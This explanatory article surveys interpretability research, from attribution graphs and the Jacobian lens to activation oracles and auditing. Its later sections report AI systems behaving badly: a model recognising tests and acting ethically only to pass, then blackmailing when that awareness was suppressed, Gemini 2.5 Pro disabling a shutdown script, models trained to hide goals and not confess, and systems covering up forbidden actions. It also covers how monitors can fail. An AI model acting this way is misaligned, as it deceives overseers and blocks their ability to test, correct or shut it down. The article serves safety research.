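Cammarata's figures also cover only neurons. A transformer has attention heads and running vectors too, and a running vector has no neurons of its own to read. Balsam, although he works at the same company, doesn't expect any single tool to be enough. He thinks blocks of neurons are already fairly tractable, but the running vector will need something like the method that found the rabbit's ears, and attention will need a third approach that breaks the weights into parts.

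### An experiment that could separate the two views

Changing the training data would be a better way to decide between superposition and recursive generalization than more labelling, because the two views predict different results. More labelling won't settle the question, since raters would still have to judge what counts as related. inneratom-ai's planned labelling study of the 90% claim should at least show how much that figure depends on the rater.

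If two features share a neuron but seldom occur together, retraining the model on text in which they often do could help test why they share it. If the cause is superposition, the features will now interfere with each other, and the network should move them apart if it has room. If neurons grow by extending to neighbouring things, frequent co-occurrence should favour sharing. In 高's illustration, the flower neuron extended to dogs because dogs turn up in fields of flowers.

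A second version of the experiment would remove a link in a chain by training two copies of a small language model from the same random starting weights, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without the word "diy". If Cammarata is right about how the "iy" neuron developed, the neuron in the second copy should not respond to "do it yourself". Superposition gives no reason to expect this. Training is erratic enough that one pair would prove little, so the experiment would need hundreds of chains, and control runs that remove equally common words from outside the chain.

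Neither version would show whether neurons or learned features make better units for an explanation, since neurons could have orderly histories and still be a clumsy way to describe a model. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in perception experiments that test how well people can make sense of each. To test how well each describes the network, a researcher could replace every neuron's activation in a layer with the value its label predicts, do the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and express the damage from each as lost training compute, keeping the total length of the labels the same. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced most of the clock network's neurons with formulas. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues report is for neurons replaced one at a time, and errors that are harmless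 in one neuron could add up across a whole layer.

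## Tracing how a language model reached one answer

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Taken literally, the technical definition of interpretability requires an explanation of how the model produced that word. The model may have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as its capital, or Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training data that it needed no intermediate step. Labels for neurons can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't show which parts of the model influenced which others on this occasion.

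To find out how a language model reached an answer, researchers have tried drawing a graph of the influences, reading off the concepts in the middle of the computation, and training a second model to describe the activations in words.

### Drawing the influences

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's method for drawing such a graph, called an attribution graph. The first step is to train a transcoder to substitute for all the model's blocks of neurons. Each transcoder feature reads the running vector at one layer and can write to all later layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

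The imitation is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers therefore work out what the substitute gets wrong and add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also record how the attention heads shared out their attention on that prompt, and hold those shares fixed. The patched-up substitute then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, and the influences between its features simply add up:

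$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$, and $h_t$ is the total that $t$ receives. If $h_t$ is above a threshold, $t$ becomes active. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 3.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital", 0.6 directly from "Dallas" and −0.3 from an error node, for a total of 4.5.

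Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program keeps the ones that affect the output most. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

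### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt and found both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, and both sets of features together promoted "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with those features in place of the "Texas" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

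The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that route and how much from the shortcut. The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changes in output, because the intervention method holds part of the network fixed, and some effects within that part match the graph automatically.

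### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds 36 and 59 correctly, and its graph for this sum looks unlike the method that children learn. One path works with rough sizes. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92. Another path handles only the last digits, with a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. (There is also a path of middling precision.)

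The table entry for 6 and 9 is active even where no sum is written out, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through whatever changes to its weights reduce its errors, and nothing in training makes its explanations match its method.

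The model's account was partly right, since it does seem to look up 6 plus 9, but the carry is doubtful. If the model carried a 1, the tens should depend on the ones, yet suppressing the last-digit features left the rough-size path mostly intact. That is decent evidence against a carry, although the graph could have missed one.

A cleaner test would swap in a table entry that doesn't produce a carry, such as 1 plus 2. The school method would then give 83, because the tens would add to only 8. Two independent paths would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. The published swaps can't separate the two accounts in this way, because 9 plus 9 produces a carry, as 6 plus 9 does.

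### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those show only a small part of what the model did. Ameisen and colleagues list the main limits and give examples of several:

- *Attention.* Given a text about Aunt Sally that breaks off at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show why the attention heads looked there, which is the interesting part. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model picking option B but not how it identified 1945 as correct.
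- *Errors.* When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
- *Inactive features.* The model has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. An answer may depend on their silence, but a graph normally includes only active features.
- *Detail.* The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve.
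- *Complexity.* A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.
- *General rules.* A graph covers one prompt. Connections that hold across all prompts are harder to read, because features that are never active together can still have strong connections on paper.
- *Faithfulness.* The substitute may get the same result as the model by different steps.

The researchers measured some of this, mostly on a smaller 18-layer model. Without the error correction, the substitute's top prediction matched the real model's on 50% of prompts in a sample that excluded easy ones. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the real model, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.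 Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains.

Anthropic has since worked on some of these problems. RSS Parrot, an automated feed of the company's interpretability posts, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through features and adds this information to the graphs. Outsiders can make their own graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, for models that have ready-made transcoders.

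Labels remain a weak point because features that look alike can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both looked like "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was for green as a colour code in web pages, and it did matter when they asked for the code. They then gave a language model ten sets of such lookalikes and asked which feature in each set affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see what each feature connects to. The sets were deliberately hard, but a researcher who groups features by their labels can evidently include some that do not affect the answer.

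### The Jacobian lens

A lens is a less compute-intensive tool that turns the running vector at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. The simplest kind, the logit lens, takes the weights that normally convert the final vector into token scores and applies them to a middle vector instead. This works well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, where the vector encodes information differently.

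In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for that difference. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector for a small change in one number of a middle vector. The researchers compute these tables for a thousand texts and average them:

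$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ belongs to token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is that token or any later one. To read a middle vector, they then compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the model's own final table, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

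The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. As an invented example, suppose a direction in the vector raises the score of "spider" by 2 in half of all texts and the score of "8" by 4 in the 1% of texts that contain a question about legs. The average increases are 1 for "spider" and 0.04 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider". If the slopes had come only from texts with that question, the lens would have labeled it "8".

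### What the lens found

Gurnee and colleagues tried a question much like the one about Dallas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the vector and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

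Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work only because the "spider" direction has some "8" mixed into it.

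Combinations of a few lens directions, which the paper calls the J-space, account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. In a separate test on 90 two-step questions, the researchers located the intermediate concept without using the lens and split its direction into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

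The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain share a small common store, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning once it enters that store. To look for something similar in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. A single swap gave the right answer for China in all three. But across 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. The swaps worked best with countries and worst with numbers.

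They also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a range of layers. The heaviest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human workspace. The comparison concerns function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

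The lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for the task at hand. In one experiment, the prompts contained passages in languages such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the stated language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word in the lens is therefore a reason to try such a swap, but doesn't by itself explain the output.

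The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It gives an unordered collection of tokens, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication of how they relate. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

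Two later versions are meant to improve the readings. The R-lens, aimed at the early layers, computes the slopes differently, using layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces an output backwards by dividing it among the parts that contributed to it. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the texts give very noisy slopes, which spoil a plain average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also computes slopes the way the R-lens does and filters out spurious words.

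In preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. A filter would make the lists look tidier even if it made them no more accurate, so the right way to judge it is to use tests where the intermediate steps are known.

### Asking a second model

Researchers train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Its answers can express ideas that a list of words can't, such as "the user is probably a doctor, and the model has been told not to mention prices". In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used copies of the models they wanted to study and trained a small set of added weights for each copy.

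The oracle receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" preceded by some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the software adds an activation $v$ from the other model to the vector $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ without changing its direction, so activations from different layers have comparable strength.

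The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, it answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, using activations recorded during a conversation. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about texts. In the third, it received the activations for some tokens and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The third task needs no human labels, so it can use any text.

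The tests were quite different from the training. In one, 20 versions of a model had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle also matched specialised tools at identifying the kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, such as risky financial tips. On three of the four tasks, it equalled or beat every earlier method, including some that rely only on the model's replies.

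The secret-word result is impressive because the oracle was a copy of the original model from before anyone taught it a secret. The secret wasn't in the oracle's weights or its prompt, so a correct answer had to come from the activations. But the oracle was wrong almost four times out of five, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another way an oracle can mislead, called text inversion. The oracle may reconstruct the original text from an activation and then answer from that text. Given an activation from a film review, for example, it could recover "I loved every minute" and correctly report a positive sentiment, even if the model being studied had never computed one. The correct answer would therefore not show what that model had computed. The paper tries to reduce such problems with better training conversations,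 text written by the model itself, a stronger injected signal, and activations from several layers and tokens at once.

An oracle can also miss a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model's activations indicate a test or real use, and presents the two options in both orders in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

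In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and then try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Comparing the copy with the original provides a partial check on invention. A description that leaves out too much will produce a poor copy, but a false detail may do little harm, or may even help if the part that rebuilds the activation has learned to use the detail as a code. Gurnee and colleagues still count invention as a risk for all methods that produce free text.

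### Which of these are mechanistic

The Dallas question shows how the three kinds of answer differ:

| Method | What it could give | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut | Why attention moved the information where it did, and what the error nodes contain |
| Jacobian lens | "Texas" near the top of the list at middle layers | Which parts produced it, and whether the answer depended on it |
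| Activation Oracle | A sentence such as "The model is thinking about Texas" | Whether the oracle found Texas in the activation, or found Dallas and supplied Texas itself |

All three methods are mechanistic in the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, because they examine activations. The narrow sense requires a causal mechanism, and only the graph is meant to trace one from input to output. If a swap changes the answer as predicted, a lens reading becomes part of a causal explanation, but that explanation covers only one step, not how the model reached it. An oracle's answer is a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's sense. It can be correct and useful for choosing what to test, but it comes from a second network whose workings nobody has explained.

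The graph does not clearly meet one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, that an explanation must refer to things that exist inside the network, because its features belong to the transcoder. When swapping Texas for California produces "Sacramento", that is good evidence that the features correspond to something real, but researchers never test most of a graph's connections this way. Drawing the graph with the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues have done, would avoid the problem. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, keeping only the strongest activations, and found them harder to interpret and less accurate than transcoder features. If the more recent work on neurons holds up, researchers may be able to drop the transcoder, though they would still have to explain the attention.

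## What the technical work has and has not achieved

Researchers hoped to use these methods to find problems in models, as well as to explain single answers such as how a model names the capital of Texas. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run he wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would detect tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Developers would use it before and after retraining a model, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment.

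That plan involves finding problems, tracing their causes, repairing them and being able to say that a model is safe. An older ambition to explain a whole network motivated it. These goals are partly independent, since a tool can detect a problem that nobody can explain.

### Explaining a whole network

The best complete explanation is still the one for the tiny network that adds numbers modulo 113. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered about 3% of the model's concepts at most.

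Neel Nanda, who led the clock study and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave up on the most ambitious vision of interpretability in 2025. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarised him as thinking it was "probably dead". That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the obstacles, including overlapping features, dictionary errors and backup parts.

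Another obstacle is that models increasingly work as agents. An attribution graph explains one token, but an agent that spends hours on a programming task writes many thousands, picks each one partly at random, and reads the output of other programs. Even a perfect graph for every token would not explain the run as a whole.

The team also saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete with leading models. Guide Labs' model is the best counterexample so far, but only its last stage is interpretable.

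Anthropic kept full explanation as its main goal for longer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the company's team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was having more success translating internal activity into text. It will continue some basic research on how models think and generalise. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable is more encouraging for full explanation, but so far it covers only a model's parts.

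### The hidden-objective audit

In early 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether these tools can detect a hidden problem in a model. One group trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, even where the scores were mistaken. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four other teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden goal, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

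According to Amodei, some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But since they also had the training data, their success doesn't show that they needed those tools. Sam Marks, who led the audit, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to activations, was a good alternative. He took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability in general was less necessary than he had believed.

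Interpretability helped but probably wasn't essential. The result comes from one model with one planted goal, and it might be different for an auditor who has the weights but not the data.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. The researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a mild or a strict method. Each combination of behaviour and training gave one model, 56 in all.

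The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if at least one was right. It ran 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
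| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's answer supplied by the agent, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best three tools need no access to activations, and the five that read or change activations did worse overall. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only the mild training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse on models with strict training against confessing.

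Some tools gave good clues when the researchers tested them in isolation but didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, couldn't separate the useful clues from the noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis.

The comparison is slightly biased against the tools that use activations. Three of them, including the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, which might not cover a subject like AI regulation, whereas the best tools let the agent tell the helper what to ask about. The average also includes honesty steering, which was harmful. The two strongest activation tools, the oracle and a vector for steering the model towards confession, each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

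AuditBench makes detection look easier than it is. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent had ten guesses. An auditor with ten suspicions about a real model wouldn't know which was right, or whether anything was wrong. To measure false alarms, the benchmark would have to include models with nothing to find.

A newer tool, which describes a model's activations in words, did better in a similar test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool outperformed agents with other methods and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is encouraging because access to training data had made the 2025 audit easier.

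### A model that recognised the test

The planted behaviours all show up in what a model does, if the investigator thinks to ask about the right subject. Problems are harder to find in a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

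Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to make the model less aware of the tests. The simplest way to build one is to take the activations at some layer for a prompt that reads like a test and for one that reads like real use, and subtract:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

The difference $v$ is a rough direction for "this is a test". During a new run, the researchers replace the activations $h$ with $h'$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of that direction to remove. Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time when the researchers partly suppressed its awareness of the tests.

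This is probably the best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a problem that does not show in its behaviour. The method was also simple, and it did not require knowing how the model recognised a test. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The true rate could be higher, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is telling whether such behaviour depends on awareness of the test or is a side effect of the steering.

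Anthropic has since found that a model can believe it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked these findings with other methods.

### Simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. To find out whether the work had been worthwhile, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on a task that people outside the field also care about, telling from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. They published the results in March 2025.

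They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations $x$ at one layer,

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and treats a high $s$ as a sign of harmful intent. A sparse probe does the same with only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

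The probes' training set contained 4,046 requests, and the test set contained 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless requests looked harmful. For example, some in the training set asked the model to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text, and some in the test set asked it to repeat such a text in capitals.

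On the unfamiliar requests, the linear probe scored a harmful request above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the autoencoder was losing some of the relevant information.

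The features were useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the comparison, and the fix probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well. In their own comparison across many datasets, sparse probes rarely performed best.

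Marks disputes what the experiment shows about sparse autoencoders. He argues that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not give a probe that works better on unfamiliar requests. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the people who labelled the requests chose the category "harmful intent". If the model's own concept is slightly different, a probe trained on their labels will outperform the dictionary, although the dictionary may describe the model better. A fairer test would be predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

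A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to build a working detector, but Marks has the better argument about how to judge whether the dictionary is accurate.

The linear probe isn't a success in understanding the model either. It gives a score but doesn't show how the model interpreted the request, and Marks doesn't count a probe used this way as interpretability.

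Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. By December the team had turned this into a general policy, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project starts from a safety goal and a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that stands in for the goal. Researchers first try the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't look inside the model, and usually check after about two weeks whether the project is making progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as its main example.

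### Finding the cause

Google DeepMind's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was working through a series of maths problems on a computer. Its instructions said the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

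Google DeepMind reports that researchers investigated a model's apparent self-preservation by reading its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations. They found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems it was given and let the computer shut down. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

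Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, investigators will learn less from written reasoning and depend more on activations.

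Interpretability researchers also have more to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on several investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

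Such investigations are harder to grade than an audit with a planted goal, because nobody knows the right answer. A good check is to remove the suspected cause and run the situation again, as the Gemini researchers did by changing one instruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the prompt, among other methods, to check what their tool had found about Opus 4.6. So researchers have useful ways to find causes, but the clearest published success didn't require looking inside the model.

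### Repair

Interpretability is most useful for repair when the training data doesn't distinguish a good habit from a bad one. In a project supervised by DeepMind researchers, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang studied data in which every example contained a misleading cue, so ordinary training gave the model no reason to ignore it. They identified directions in the activations representing the unwanted concept and removed them during training. Google DeepMind reports that this prevented cases of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general.

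Marks and his colleagues had earlier tried something similar on a program that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a clue. They picked out the sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to be about gender and switched them off. The method needed no examples in which gender was a misleading clue to profession. But deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and is less confident that the method will work on harder ones.

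Sparse autoencoders have done poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from models. Steering can also have unwanted effects. In AuditBench, steering with an honesty vector made the investigator less successful.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's practical record with a different kind of example, the study of tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention whatever the text is about. Studying these tokens has led to fundamental improvements in how engineers build models, which is a real achievement. But much of that work was informal analysis and trial and error, so it only weakly supports the project of mapping features and circuits.

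### Assurance

Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include giving people greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. This is the hardest goal because it requires evidence that something is absent. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks a failure to find any "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

An invented example shows why. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and an audit tool finds 58% of such problems, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model has a problem falls from 10% to

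$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

If the tool finds only 20% of such problems, the chance falls to 8.2%. Nobody knows the detection rate for real problems, and planted ones are a doubtful guide to it because AuditBench's results varied so much with how the researchers had trained the model. A positive finding is easier to use because investigators can test it directly.

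Companies can also monitor a model in use, checking its actions, written output or activations for signs of a problem. A monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic safeguard. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, warns that many such techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

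Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can produce false details and miss concepts, so an alarm needs checking, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The monitors can still add protection if they catch some problems that other safeguards miss.

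### Whether to keep trying for full explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the mechanistic programme was a mistake from the start. They compare neural networks to the weather and the human mind, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron.

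Their main argument is that leading models are too large to explain briefly without leaving things out. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation will mostly omit the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

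Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Besides saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, they point to a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried different texts. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and prefer representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons.

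The argument about size is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much less so against a short answer to one question. "The model behaves well because it recognises the test" leaves out nearly everything about Sonnet 4.5, yet it was still well worth knowing. That discovery, made after their article, weakens their claim about returns. But it also supports their alternative, because steering with a single direction is the kind of method they recommend.

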